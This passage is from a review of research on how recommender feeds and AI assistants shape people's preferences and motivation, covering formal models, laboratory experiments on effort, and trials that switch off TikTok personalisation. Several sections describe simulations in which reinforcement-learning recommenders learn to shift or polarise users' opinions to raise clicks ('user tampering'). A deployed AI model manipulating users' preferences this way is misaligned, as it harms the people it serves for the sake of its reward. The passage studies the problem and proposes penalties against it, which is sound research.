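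Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the most engaging content is close to the best for users if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. When the most engaging content is not the best for users, it must either be more moreish than the best content or take longer to satisfy people while giving them less per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. A platform could check for this problem by asking people after a visit how worthwhile it was. As visits get longer, the reported benefit should eventually fall if moreishness exceeds span and eventually rise if span exceeds moreishness.

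The model can also represent reminders to take a break as items that have no value or pull and don't change the user's interest in the feed. In the table's feed with a moreishness of 0.9, replacing one item in ten with a break shortens the average visit from 14 items to about 10, including breaks, and raises the net benefit from 1 to about 5. On a feed with little moreishness, the same breaks would mostly be a nuisance.

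The impulsive self behaves much like cue-triggered wanting, so of the four predictions about motivation, this model comes closest to compulsion. But p is a property of the content and stays the same however much the user watches. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that models of addiction also let past consumption change how much a person gets from later consumption. In their own model, repeated visits neither strengthen the user's impulse to keep watching nor change how much she wants other things. People could therefore regret their time on a feed even if it had never changed what they want.

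### Tastes that drift

The simplest way to let preferences change is to assume that people come to like what they see. Let w stand for a user's taste for clips as opposed to lectures, where 0 means that she wants only lectures and 1 that she wants only clips. At each step her taste moves a tenth of the way towards what the feed shows her:

New w = w + 0.1 × (share of clips shown − w)

She starts at 0.55. If the feed shows only clips, the first step adds 0.1 × 0.45 and takes her to 0.595. Each later step adds less, and after ten steps she is at about 0.84. If 55 per cent of the items are clips, matching her current taste, the term in brackets is zero and she stays at 0.55.

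The first outcome can happen without anyone planning it. Suppose the software shows whichever kind of item she is more likely to choose. Because she starts at 0.55, it shows her clips every time. Her neighbour, who starts at 0.45, sees only lectures and drops to about 0.16. The two began with almost the same tastes, and the feed's later predictions about each of them look increasingly accurate because the feed has helped to make them true.

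The drift rule and its rate of a tenth are assumptions. Researchers have measured a feedback loop on a real platform, in an experiment with sleep reminders, but this rule does not come from such data. It also makes recovery easy, since ten steps of an even mix would bring the user from 0.84 back to about 0.62. Because w is a share, any loss of interest in lectures counts as a gain in interest in clips. The rule can therefore describe redirected desire, but it cannot represent a user who stops caring about both.

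*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulates a more realistic feedback loop. The paradox is that some studies find recommendations broaden what each person consumes while making people more like one another. The simulation starts from the real purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 users of the music service Last.fm, then adds two years of simulated choices. For each choice, a simulated user either picks from the recommender's list of 20 items or chooses independently. The share of choices made from the list, called the adoption rate, ranges from 0% to 100%. The simulation retrains the recommender every month on the resulting choices, and the paper repeats the process with eight kinds of recommender.

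At the end of the two years, the Last.fm users who had relied more on recommendations spread their listening more evenly, but the effect on Amazon was slight. As a group, though, the Amazon customers converged on the same products. With one recommender, the Gini coefficient for purchases across products (a measure of inequality that is 0 when every product sells equally) rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everybody did. Another recommender, which suggests items similar to a user's past choices, shifted some purchases towards obscure products, and on Last.fm it made users slightly less alike. The results depended heavily on the algorithm and the kind of product.

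The researchers then tracked each simulation month by month and found that individual diversity kept falling at every adoption rate. They conclude that the feedback loop steadily narrows what people consume, and that the apparent broadening is an illusion. The results don't support so strong a conclusion, because diversity also fell among users who never followed a recommendation. Their independent choices were mostly items that were already popular or that they had chosen before, which could produce the narrowing by itself. The way diversity is measured may also contribute. Someone who has bought coffee once and a kettle once has perfectly even purchases. If a year later she has bought coffee twelve times and a kettle only once, her purchases look far less diverse, although her tastes are the same.

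### Why looking further ahead creates an incentive

In the drift example, the software changes the user by accident. Software that takes account of later engagement can gain from changing her. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate this with a man called Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories but would come to love them if a system showed him one. The first conspiracy theory scores −100, because Bob hates it. Each one after that scores +100. If leaving him alone scores zero, the totals are:

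- over one step, −100
- over two steps, −100 + 100 = 0
- over three steps, −100 + 100 + 100 = 100

Software that counts only the next step does best by leaving Bob alone, but software that counts three or more does best by converting him. The number of steps it counts is called the horizon. "Incentive" means only that training favours higher-scoring behaviour, so the software needs no intention to manipulate anyone.

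Carroll and colleagues build this into the Markov decision process, a standard tool for studying decisions over time. The ordinary version specifies the possible situations, the actions available in each, the probability that each action leads to each new situation, and a fixed rule for scoring the results. Their version adds the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change this state, which determines how results are scored. A recommender that learns to maximise total clicks scores each moment by the user's preferences at that moment, so Bob's enthusiasm after his conversion counts in full.

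They prove a general version of the result for cases with two possible states of mind and a change that cannot be undone. If the system can achieve a higher average score after the change than it could without it, then every best strategy over a long enough horizon includes the change. This is because converting the user lowers the score by a fixed amount, while the gain keeps accumulating.

The incentive matters in practice only if companies train recommenders this way. X's published ranking score covers a single post, so it is short-sighted in this sense. But YouTube and Meta have worked on recommenders that use reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward over time.

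Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, describe how a recommender system could learn to change its users' opinions. Recommendations affect a user's opinions, her opinions affect what she clks on later, and the system is rewarded for those clicks. If the system can increase its reward this way, it can learn what they call "user tampering". To test whether it has done so, they would compare it with a system trained in an otherwise identical world where recommendations had no effect on opinions. If the two would ever recommend different things in the same situation, the first is exploiting its influence on opinions. This comparison is possible in a simulation but not on a real platform.

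In their simulation, the software recommended 30 political articles in a row to a reader, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. A strongly left-wing reader began with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance of clicking on each of the other types. Drawing on evidence that exposure to opposing views can polarise people, the researchers added a rule that seeing articles from the other side made a partisan reader more likely to click on articles from her own side.

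The software learned to exploit this. For the first quarter of the sequence, it mostly showed centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed which side the reader was on. If she was left-wing, it then switched to right-wing articles, even though she rarely clicked on them. For the second half it went back to left-wing articles, which she now clicked on more often than she would have at the start. It did the reverse for right-wing readers and showed the centrist what he already liked, since the rule did not affect him.

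A much cruder strategy did about as well. It recommended at random for the first ten articles and then stuck to the source with the best record. Polarising readers therefore improved the software's results very little, but the software learned to do it each time the researchers retrained it. If real feeds are similar, a company could give up this kind of influence and lose little, but it could not rely on training to prevent it. Kasirzadeh and Evans stress that their simulation is simple and that they wrote the polarising rule themselves, so the result shows only that software can find and use such an effect where one exists.

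*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, a 2022 paper by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, compares the two horizons. The simulated users gradually adopted whatever preferences they expected the feed to satisfy. The researchers made users with certain preferences choose more predictably, so the software could increase engagement by shifting other users towards those preferences. They then judged the items users chose by three sets of preferences: the users' own at the time, those they had started with, and those they would have developed with a random feed.

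| Preferences used to judge the items | Short-sighted recommender | Long-horizon recommender | Long-horizon recommender with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The user's at the start | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those a random feed would have produced | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The system that planned ahead raised engagement by 31 per cent compared with the short-sighted one, but the items users chose had no value by their original preferences. The last column gives the results when the system also had to score well by the other two sets of preferences. Users then chose items they would have valued from the start. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but it is about 30 per cent, which leaves engagement lower than under the short-sighted system.

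To make the method usable on a real platform, they also trained a model to predict a new recommender's effect on people's preferences before its release, using only past choices. The model correctly ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one, but overestimated the unpenalised system's scores. When they trained the software on choices simulated by this model, the unpenalised system's scores on the three measures totalled 3.36, while the model's estimate was 7.17. The researchers acknowledge that they chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded, and that not every real setting is like that.

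A short horizon is not a reliable safeguard either. The short-sighted recommender in this simulation pushed users towards the same preferences, though less strongly. Some harmful influence also works only in the short run. Clickbait, for example, gets a click now but makes people trust the feed less later, so a recommender with a longer horizon can learn to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues (2024) note that this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

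### Compared with what?

Saying that a feed changed someone's preferences means comparing them with what they would otherwise have been. The easiest baseline is what the person wanted at the start, but people's tastes change anyway. Carroll and colleagues (2022) would ideally use the preferences someone would develop with access to all content, the ability to take it all in, and full control over how their tastes evolved. No such person exists, so they instead use a feed that picks items at random and call the resulting changes "natural".

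When a feed's influence is measured against a random feed, the result depends on the catalogue the random feed draws from. In the drift example, ten steps of an all-clips feed move the user from 0.55 to 0.84, a shift of 0.29. If half the catalogue is clips, a random feed would have moved her to about 0.52, so the all-clips feed's influence is 0.33. If 80 per cent of the catalogue is clips, a random feed would have moved her to 0.71, so the influence is 0.13, although she has seen the same clips and ended up with the same tastes. A platform could therefore appear to influence people less by filling its catalogue with clips. The feed that matched her taste and left her at 0.55 also counts as having influenced her, because a random feed would have changed her taste.

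A baseline also does not settle which of a person's preferences the system should serve. The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues compares eight answers and finds a fault in each. Serving the preferences people have at each moment rewards the system for turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and so does serving the preferences they end up with. Serving their initial preferences can trap them. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned what he liked, it would work to keep him one and to win him back if he began to doubt. It can also make people miserable. Derek has always wanted to be a poet but would hate the life, and a system that served his ambition would keep pushing him to write long after he came to loathe it.

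A system that serves only the preferences people would have developed without it can't help them develop better ones. A system could instead pursue people's current preferences without ever altering how those preferences would have evolved, but in most of the paper's examples this constraint leaves it unable to do anything. A system that ignores the future can end up promoting clickbait. Treating one set of preferences as correct requires somebody to decide which set that is.

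The remaining proposal permits influence only if every version of the person, before and after, would consider it at least as good as having no system. This protects Bob, but in his case only doing nothing passes the test. The test would also rule out many changes that people are glad of. A child may hate piano practice at first and later love it, and the model could represent this with the same numbers as Bob's case with conspiracy theories, so it cannot distinguish educating someone from corrupting him. It also has no explicit place for second-order desires, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge.

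*Constructive Alignment*, a 2026 proposal by Kanwal and Tran, accounts for such desires more fully. It divides preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values, all of which can change. A system would try to improve the person's well-being within several limits. For example, it should not set her short-term wants against her deeper commitments, and she should later endorse the outcome. Later endorsement is a weak test on its own, since the converted Bob would endorse everything that had happened to him.

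Another limit therefore applies to the system's influence itself. At each moment, the system would estimate the gap between the person's expected preferences and those she would have had under a baseline. Neither this gap nor its total over time could exceed a set amount. Kanwal and Tran say that the right baseline depends on the context. In some cases it might be minimal intervention, but for teaching software it might be a human tutor, since teaching is meant to change the pupil. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention fails when a person is already on a harmful course, such as addiction.

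Kanwal and Tran explain sensibly why no single baseline will do, but they leave whoever builds the system to choose the baseline, how to measure the gap and how large the limits should be. They have not tested the scheme. Because their formula compares average preferences, it could also wrongly show no influence from a feed that was equally likely to make someone strongly prefer clips or strongly prefer lectures.

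### Losing agency and resisting influence

Some researchers think limits on a system's influence should be separate from the goal of giving people what they want. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that a system built to do what people intend will tend to change their intentions, because that can be easier than fulfilling them. By agency they mean the ability to predict the results of one's actions and to make changes in the world. They warn that people could lose this ability while still feeling in control. They are mainly concerned with AI more capable than humans, but the mechanism they describe applies to any system that learns from people's choices while recommending what to choose.

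In simulations by Mitelut and colleagues, a system recommends actions and revises its estimate of each one's value as results come in. Even a truthful system that forces nothing on anyone can narrow a person's choices. If several options are equally good but one happens to give good results early, the system recommends it more often, the person tries the others less, and neither learns that the others are just as good. When the simulated systems could also affect people's values, they changed those values drastically, even if their influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. The researchers propose hard limits on such influence and a separate penalty for reducing people's agency.

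The simulations show that this loss can happen in simple environments, but a few simulations cannot establish the much stronger claim that systems which follow people's intentions will converge on it. Having fewer options also differs from apathy, since someone left with a single goal may pursue it relentlessly.

Users in the models described so far do little to resist the recommender's influence. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models a user who notices that her opinions are shifting and starts to ignore recommendations. Opinions range from −1 to 1. Her new opinion is a weighted average of her original opinion, the current opinions of the people around her and, if she clicks on it, the recommended item.

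In a simplified example without other people, the user's own current opinion takes their place, and the weights are 0.5 for her original opinion, 0.3 for her current one and 0.2 for the item. Her original opinion is 0 and the feed always recommends items at 1. If she clicks on everything, her opinion settles at about 0.29. If she then stops clicking, it falls below 0.05 within two steps and keeps returning towards 0. The drift rule for clips and lectures did not pull the user back towards her starting point, whereas this model assumes that her original opinion always does. How long a feed's influence lasts depends almost entirely on which assumption is closer to the truth, and neither model can show which one is.

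The cautious user reduces her chance of clicking whenever her opinion is too far from her original one. If her limit is 0.2 and she halves her chance each time, every click in this example takes her to the limit, so a user who starts with an 80 per cent chance of clicking is down to 10 per cent after three clicks. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that her chance of clicking eventually falls to zero if the recommendations and her neighbours' opinions are far enough from her original view. Resisting limits the feed's influence but doesn't end it, because her neighbours can still pass on what they have picked up from the feed. Under conditions the researchers derive, she does better by resisting if she cares enough about keeping her opinions compared with enjoying the content.

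Her rule can only lower her chance of clicking, so she keeps avoiding the feed even after her opinion has recovered. It also requires her to remember her original opinion and tell how far she has moved from it, which would be difficult if the change were gradual. Most importantly, when she ignores a recommendation, she loses only the content she misses. She needs no self-control to do it, whereas the user in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, once hooked, cannot stop even when she wants to.

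## Laboratory experiments on removing effort and choice

In a laboratory, experimenters can remove the effort from a task for randomly chosen participants, then compare how hard both groups try at the next task. These experiments can test parts of the causal chain that the formal models leave out. Most recent ones use an AI chatbot instead of a feed, so they remove effort from work, whereas a feed mostly removes it from leisure.

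### Measuring willingness to work

In *Worth the 'EEfRT'?*, Treadway, Buckholtz and colleagues (2009) introduced the Effort Expenditure for Rewards Task. They adapted it from experiments in which rats chose between a little food for little work and more food for more work.

On each trial, the participant picks one of two jobs. The easy job is to press a button 30 times in 7 seconds with the index finger of her stronger hand, for a chance to win $1. The hard job is to press it 100 times in 21 seconds with the little finger of her weaker hand, for a chance to win between $1.24 and $4.30. The screen shows the prize for the hard job and the chance that the trial will pay out, which is 12, 50 or 88 per cent whichever job she picks. She has five seconds to choose.

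Suppose the hard job offers $3 and the chance of winning is 50 per cent. A participant would win an average of 50 cents from the easy job and $1.50 from the hard one, but the hard job takes more than three times as many presses. At a 12 per cent chance, the averages fall to 12 cents and 36 cents, and she might reasonably decide that the extra 24 cents isn't worth the effort.

Her score is the share of trials on which she chooses the hard job, so 20 hard choices in the 50 trials analysed would give 0.40. No score is ideal. The session lasts twenty minutes and a hard trial takes twice as long as an easy one, so someone who always chooses the hard job may run out of time before the best prizes appear. The score is useful for comparing different people, or the same person at different times.

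Treadway and colleagues tested 61 people. All of them completed at least 96 per cent of their trials, so the score reflected willingness more than physical ability. People with more anhedonia (reduced interest or pleasure in rewards) chose the hard job less often. According to *Loss of effort in chronic low-back pain patients*, depressed patients also tend to be less willing to make an effort.

The link is less clear in healthy people. *Objective measures of reward sensitivity and motivation* compared non-patients with high and low anhedonia on a different task and found no difference in how much physical force they exerted for rewards. Motivation questionnaires often correlate only weakly with behavioural tests, as *Examining the reliability and validity of two versions of the Effort-Expenditure for Rewards Task* points out, possibly because many of the tests are unreliable. Such a test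 could therefore miss a small loss of motivation in healthy users of a feed.

The task also keeps the prize on the screen, so it does not test whether a person will pursue a goal without a cue.

### Effort as a cost and a source of value

People generally avoid mental effort. *Need for cognition moderates the relief of avoiding cognitive effort* describes experiments in which participants preferred the less demanding option even when both options took the same time and led to the same number of mistakes. In another experiment, people accepted physical pain to avoid mental work. This evidence suggests that a feed that spares people from searching gives them something they want.

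But effort can also make a result more valuable. The psychologists Michael Inzlicht, Amitai Shenhav and Christopher Olivola named this combination the "effort paradox" in 2018. *Why it is worth making an effort with GenAI* (2025) gives the example of people who find a meal more rewarding if they shopped for and cooked it than if it was delivered. The best-known case is the "IKEA effect". Michael Norton and colleagues had some people assemble a storage box and offered others the same box ready-made. The people who had built theirs were willing to pay more for it, an effect that depended on their finishing the assembly.

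Because the experimenters decided who did the work, these results give some support to Stiegler's claim that effort gives things meaning, but they are weaker evidence about wanting. *A computational account of why more valuable goals seem to require more effortful actions* notes that some researchers explain such results as people justifying the effort they have already made. If so, the extra value comes after the work, and someone who is proud of the wardrobe she built may still pay for the next one to come assembled.

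Some people choose effort in advance. In *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice*, participants strongly preferred the easier task overall, but a minority sometimes picked the harder one, especially when it might pay more. *Modeling Dynamic Allocation of Effort in a Sequential Task Using Discounting Models* describes a number-sorting task in which a quarter of participants kept making the effort even when it earned them nothing extra. Some found the sorting interesting, some wanted to stay in practice, and some didn't want to wait idly for the next trial. The sorting may also have been too easy to deter anyone.

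*Effort produces after-effects costly for others but valued for self* reports that having made an effort could increase the value of a reward when participants earned it for themselves, but reduced its value when the money went to someone else.

Removing effort can therefore remove value, most plausibly when people would have finished the work and kept what they made. This applies poorly to searching for a video, because the searcher ends up with something someone else made. These experiments also don't test whether people who are spared effort become less willing to make an effort later.

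### Switching between videos

*Fast-Forward to Boredom* (Tam and Inzlicht, 2024) reports seven experiments, with 1,223 people in total, on whether switching between videos relieves boredom.

The researchers first confirmed that boredom leads to switching. When 140 American adults spent ten minutes with a set of dull videos, they typically skipped eight times, compared with four for interesting videos. The researchers then asked 231 students to imagine watching with and without the option to switch. The students expected switching to be less boring, and 81 per cent said they would choose it.

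In the other five experiments, participants tried both. In the first of these, they spent ten minutes with one video that they couldn't skip, and ten minutes with seven shorter videos that they could skip freely. About half the tests used each order, and pilot testing had shown that the videos were about equally interesting. Participants then rated their boredom from 1 to 7. The last column gives the difference, measured in standard deviations (Cohen's d). Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small.

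| Participants | Material | Boredom without switching | Boredom with switching | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 159 students | Several short videos or one longer one | 3.26 | 3.72 | 0.25 |
| 166 students | A long video, with or without skipping forward | 3.02 | 3.47 | 0.23 |
| 174 students | YouTube videos they chose themselves | 2.49 | 2.74 | 0.16 |
| 178 American adults | Online articles | 2.57 | 2.58 | 0.01 |
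| 175 American adults | Several short videos or one longer one | 2.38 | 2.40 | 0.01 |

The students were wrong about what would bore them, which is a mild case of wanting something without liking it more. But the effect was small, and there was no overall effect in the two older and more varied samples. Even in the YouTube experiment, satisfaction, attention and meaning did not differ between the two conditions.

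The YouTube experiment is the closest to ordinary use because students had the site's personalised recommendations, but they had them in both conditions, so the comparison does not measure the effect of personalisation. Searching may have affected the results, though. Before the ten minutes without switching, students could take as long as they liked to find one video, and they took about two minutes. In the other condition, any searching came out of the ten minutes. Choosing with some care may have made the video more absorbing, or it may just have led to a better video.

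Among the adults, those who read the single article after a spell of switching rated their boredom higher (3.07) than those who read it first (2.13). Switching was about equally boring whether it came first (2.63) or second (2.54). The experiment with adults watching videos produced a similar pattern, and participants who began by switching felt more strongly that they were missing other videos. Tam and Inzlicht suggest that a few minutes of switching may raise people's standards, so that a single item then seems dull.

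If that is right, it is the closest these experiments come to showing that a feed makes people worse at staying with one thing. But the researchers had not predicted this result, and it comes from comparing different groups of people. Participants may instead have grown more bored as the session went on. Any carry-over lasted only minutes.

Boredom is very different from apathy. Tam and Inzlicht, following earlier researchers, define boredom as "wanting, but being unable, to engage in satisfying activity". An apathetic viewer would have stopped looking for something satisfying to do, but a bored viewer still wants it, and her boredom may make her put down the phone.

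### Ratings that follow the recommendation

Recommendations can also affect how much people say they like something. Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues tested this in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013). Before watching a television programme, participants saw a rating that supposedly predicted how much they would like it. The experimenters had set this rating high or low themselves. After watching, participants gave their own ratings, which moved towards the number they had seen.

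This resembles anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary number to pull people's estimates towards it. Adomavicius and colleagues found that the pull depended on whether participants thought the recommender was reliable, so participants were not reacting only to the number. In another experiment, they altered predictions by varying amounts, and larger alterations generally moved people's ratings further.

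Later work by the same group suggested that the effect extends to how much people will pay. In *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* (2018), participants offered more for songs with higher recommendations, which the researchers had assigned at random. Participants did so even when they had to listen to a sample of the song before naming a price.

These results are better evidence that recommendations redirect desire than that they cause apathy, since a recommendation raised people's valuations as readily as it lowered them. They also concern a single judgement made straight after seeing a score. TikTok does not show users a predicted star rating for the next clip, and a clip's position in a feed may be a weaker signal, or one that users don't notice. The experiments also do not show whether participants who overrated a programme would have made any effort to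 watch the next episode.

### Working alone after help from AI

The most direct tests of whether reducing people's effort weakens their later motivation come from research on chatbots. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In each, two groups worked on the same problems, one with GPT-5 available in a sidebar and the other unaided. In the fraction experiments, the chatbot already had the solutions, so participants could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone the same three final problems. Participants could skip any problem.

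| Final problems | People analysed | Solved by controls | Solved after AI help | Skipped by controls | Skipped after AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 74% | 57% | 11% | 20% |
| Fractions, with an unaided pretest | 585 | 77% | 71% | 7% | 10% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 89% | 76% | 1% | 8% |

Liu and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in their first experiment. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but the chatbot could solve those problems for participants in the AI group who struggled with fractions. The rule excluded 43 of the 163 controls but only 6 of the 191 participants with AI, so the remaining controls were probably better at fractions from the start than the remaining AI group.

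In the second experiment, the researchers used an unaided pretest to decide whom to exclude instead. They also gave the controls a sidebar and then removed it, in case losing part of the screen was disruptive. The difference in skipping shrank from nine percentage points to three and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.24). The people who had used AI still solved fewer problems than the controls. The difference in skipping was clear again in the reading experiment, where the researchers also counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip.

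Whether people skipped problems seemed to depend on how they had used the chatbot. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of those with access said they had mainly asked for answers, and this group skipped 13 per cent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification skipped 5 per cent, slightly less than the controls. The groups had performed similarly in the pretest, but they had chosen how to use the chatbot, so people who wanted to finish quickly may have been more likely both to ask for answers and to skip.

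Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of persistence separate from ability, because a wrong answer carried no penalty. This claim seems too strong, because the controls had just practised on similar problems, and someone who can't see how to begin has less reason to try. Correct answers also earned no extra money, so the experiments measured willingness to make an unrewarded effort on an online platform, whereas Treadway's task measures willingness to work for a reward.

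The researchers suggest two ways AI help might reduce persistence. Quick answers may change people's sense of how long a task should take, so working alone feels more laborious. And people who never struggle with a problem may not find out what they can do.

The evidence for the first explanation is mixed. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), an experiment with 1,237 people, participants expected AI to make them faster at simple tasks. It did not, though they reported less effort when using it. But they accurately predicted how long the tasks would take without AI, so their sense of their own speed had not obviously shifted.

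In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), knowledge workers kept diaries while going without chatbots for four days. They often underestimated how long their work would take. Some found that choosing and revising search terms, once straightforward, had become a chore. Some put tasks off or abandoned them, and one gave up organising information, a job they would normally have given to a chatbot. This is much like what the hypothesis predicts for people who stop searching. However, the study had no comparison group, and it may be sensible to postpone a tedious job when the chatbot will be available again within days.

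Experiments that keep participants on the same kind of problem cannot show whether a loss of motivation spreads to other tasks. Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and colleagues came closer to testing this by changing the task. In four experiments with more than 3,500 people, some participants used generative AI for a task such as writing a Facebook post or a performance review, then did a different task alone. Others did both tasks without help (Braun, 2025, *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*).

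In an article republished by the American Association for Physician Leadership, the researchers report that when people moved from AI-assisted to solo work, their intrinsic motivation (wanting to do something because it is interesting) fell by an average of 11 per cent and their boredom rose by 20 per cent. Both stayed fairly steady in people who worked alone throughout.

Participants also felt less in control while working with AI. When they went back to working alone, their sense of control recovered but their motivation fell. A survey that measured only their sense of control would have recorded the return to solo work as an improvement.

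Wu and colleagues think that AI removes the most stimulating parts of a task, which makes the next task feel duller by contrast. This doesn't necessarily mean that people have lost any capacity for motivation. The outcomes were also ratings of how people felt, and bored people sometimes work hard anyway.

Another experiment found that people made less effort when told that AI had done a creative task, even though this saved them no work. Nikolova and colleagues, who summarise the study for Brookings in *When people think AI did the creative work*, showed 3,628 people in the United States and the Netherlands the same three slogans encouraging people to drink more water. They told half that a marketing professional had written the slogans and the other half that AI software had. Everyone could then suggest their own slogan. About 26 per cent did so, and the AI label lowered that rate by 3.4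 percentage points, or roughly 13 per cent.

The participants had all done the same work, so lack of practice cannot explain the difference. Those who saw the AI label also found the task slightly less meaningful. People may try less because they think their contribution matters less, and the chatbot experiments cannot easily separate this from a loss of persistence.

The experiments make it plausible that removing effort from one task can reduce people's interest in the next, but they are much weaker evidence for a lasting decline. Liu and colleagues' sessions took about 15 minutes and ended with the test, so nobody knows whether the participants were any less persistent the next morning. The test also measured whether people skipped fraction problems, which is very different from losing interest in one's friends. The comparison with feeds is limited too, because a chatbot takes over a job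 that someone has set out to do, while a person opening a feed often has no particular goal.

### When less effort leads to more

Help can also increase later performance. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, randomly gave some undergraduates access to AI while they studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it. All the students then took a test without AI, and another a week later. Those who had used AI did better on both tests, though their advantage was smaller on the second. They also enjoyed the learning more.

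The students with AI spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching for information. The hypothesis would suggest that saving effort leads to less searching, so this result counts against it, but only partly, because the students put the time into the same assignment and had a test coming. Someone who saves ten minutes of looking for a film has no such reason to spend them on anything demanding.

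As in the fraction experiments, the type of help mattered. The advantage lasted for students who used AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. The two teams may have reached such different results because students still have plenty to do on an essay after AI has helped with the wording, while a fraction problem is finished once the answer appears.

Studies of whole courses are also somewhat encouraging. *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on students' learning motivation*, a meta-analysis, cites an eight-week programme in which Duolingo and similar tools increased Chinese university students' motivation to learn a language, partly by making them feel more in control. It also cites a study of Iranian students whose motivation and writing accuracy were higher when ChatGPT was part of their English lessons. These programmes lasted weeks, far longer than the laboratory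 sessions. But a student can be keener on a course that uses AI and still be less willing to work without it, and the hypothesis concerns that willingness.

People may be able to rely less on AI for answers without the work feeling harder. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) compared feedback on people's own thinking with rewards for effort, among people who could use an AI assistant while learning. Those who were rewarded used the assistant less in general, while those who received feedback mainly made fewer requests for complete answers. The feedback group also found the work less effortful than the reward group did, both during the lesson and on a later test without AI.

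## Trials that switch personalisation off

The chatbot experiments removed effort from a task for a few minutes. Several teams have tested anticipation more directly by removing personalisation from people's everyday feeds for at least a week. Most of these trials involved TikTok or Douyin, its Chinese counterpart. None of them measured apathy or tested how hard people would work for a reward, so they provide only indirect evidence about effortful wanting, from outcomes such as how much people used the app, how often they searched for things themselves and how long they would wait for money.

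### What replaces the personalised feed

Researchers who switch personalisation off have to choose what the feed shows instead. The simplest option is to pick posts at random. For *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) worked with an Indian platform that resembles TikTok. The platform gave about 2 million users posts drawn at random from everything published in their language.

TikTok introduced a feed of popular videos in the European Union as an alternative to its personalised feed, to comply with EU law, according to the trade news site Tubefilter (2023). Masciantonio and Gugushvili ran a two-week trial in which some European users switched personalisation off (*What Tiktok Personalization Reveals About Human-Ai Interaction*, 2025). Dekker, Baumgartner and Sumter moved 88 TikTok users to a less personalised feed for a week in *For you vs. for everyone* (2025).

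Three teams ran trials in China. Gao, Gao and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Personalization and Digital Addiction*, asked Douyin users to log out and watch as guests. Gong, Li and Zhang (2025), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Recommendation on Time Preference*, had students turn off recommendations in their short-video apps. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Multimodal perceptual curation for cognitive autonomy in Generation Z decision making*, changed how students used several apps at once. On TikTok, students could watch only videos from friends and accounts they followed. On YouTube, they had to turn off autoplay, pause their watch history and find videos through subscriptions or searches.

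| Trial | People | Time without the usual feed | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dekker and colleagues | 88 TikTok users | 1 week | The same people a week earlier |
| Masciantonio and Gugushvili | 612 TikTok users | 2 weeks | Users with personalisation on |
| Zhu and Wang | 200 students | 2 weeks | Students with their usual feeds |
| Gao and colleagues, 2022 | About 225 planned | 4 weeks | Usual use, and no Douyin at all |
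| Gao and colleagues, 2024–25 | 750 planned | 4 weeks | Usual use, and no Douyin at all |
| Gong and colleagues, field trial | About 200 students planned | 4 weeks | Students with default settings |
| Kalra | 231,814 users analysed | Nearly 11 months, with use analysed for the first | Users with personalised feeds |

Most of these replacements make the recommendations less accurate but still deliver one item after another without the user having to search. If people lose motivation because they never have to look for anything, a feed of random clips could do as much harm as a personalised one, and a trial comparing the two would find no difference. Zhu and Wang came closest to making people search, but they also removed autoplay and showed people more of their friends, so their results cannot isolate the effect of personalisation.

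Logging out of Douyin has a similar drawback. Users who log out also lose whatever else they used their accounts for, such as following people, commenting or exchanging messages. If they then spend less time on the app, this may be due more to losing those features than to losing personalised recommendations.

### Less use and less enjoyment

Dekker and colleagues registered their plan in advance and had participants spend the first week with their usual feed. Participants answered a daily survey and sent in screenshots of their recorded use, so the usage figures did not depend on memory. In the week with the less personalised feed, they opened TikTok less often and spent less time on it. They also reported more control over their use and less enjoyment of it.

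Everyone had the usual feed first, and no comparison group kept it for both weeks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that average use fell from 80 minutes a day to 65. If people who kept their usual feed would have dropped to 72 minutes anyway, perhaps because daily questions about TikTok made them cut down, the new feed would account for only 7 of the 15 minutes. Participants also knew their feeds had changed and could probably guess what the researchers expected.

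Kalra's trial avoids both problems. The platform gave random feeds to randomly chosen users and kept the personalised feed for a control group of about 6 million others. Users had agreed to such tests when they accepted the platform's terms, but nobody in either group knew about this one. Kalra analysed the more active users of the Hindi version. In the first month, those with personalised feeds spent close to seven hours on the app. Those with random feeds spent 35 per cent less time, a difference of about two and a half hours, and viewed 14 per cent fewer posts.

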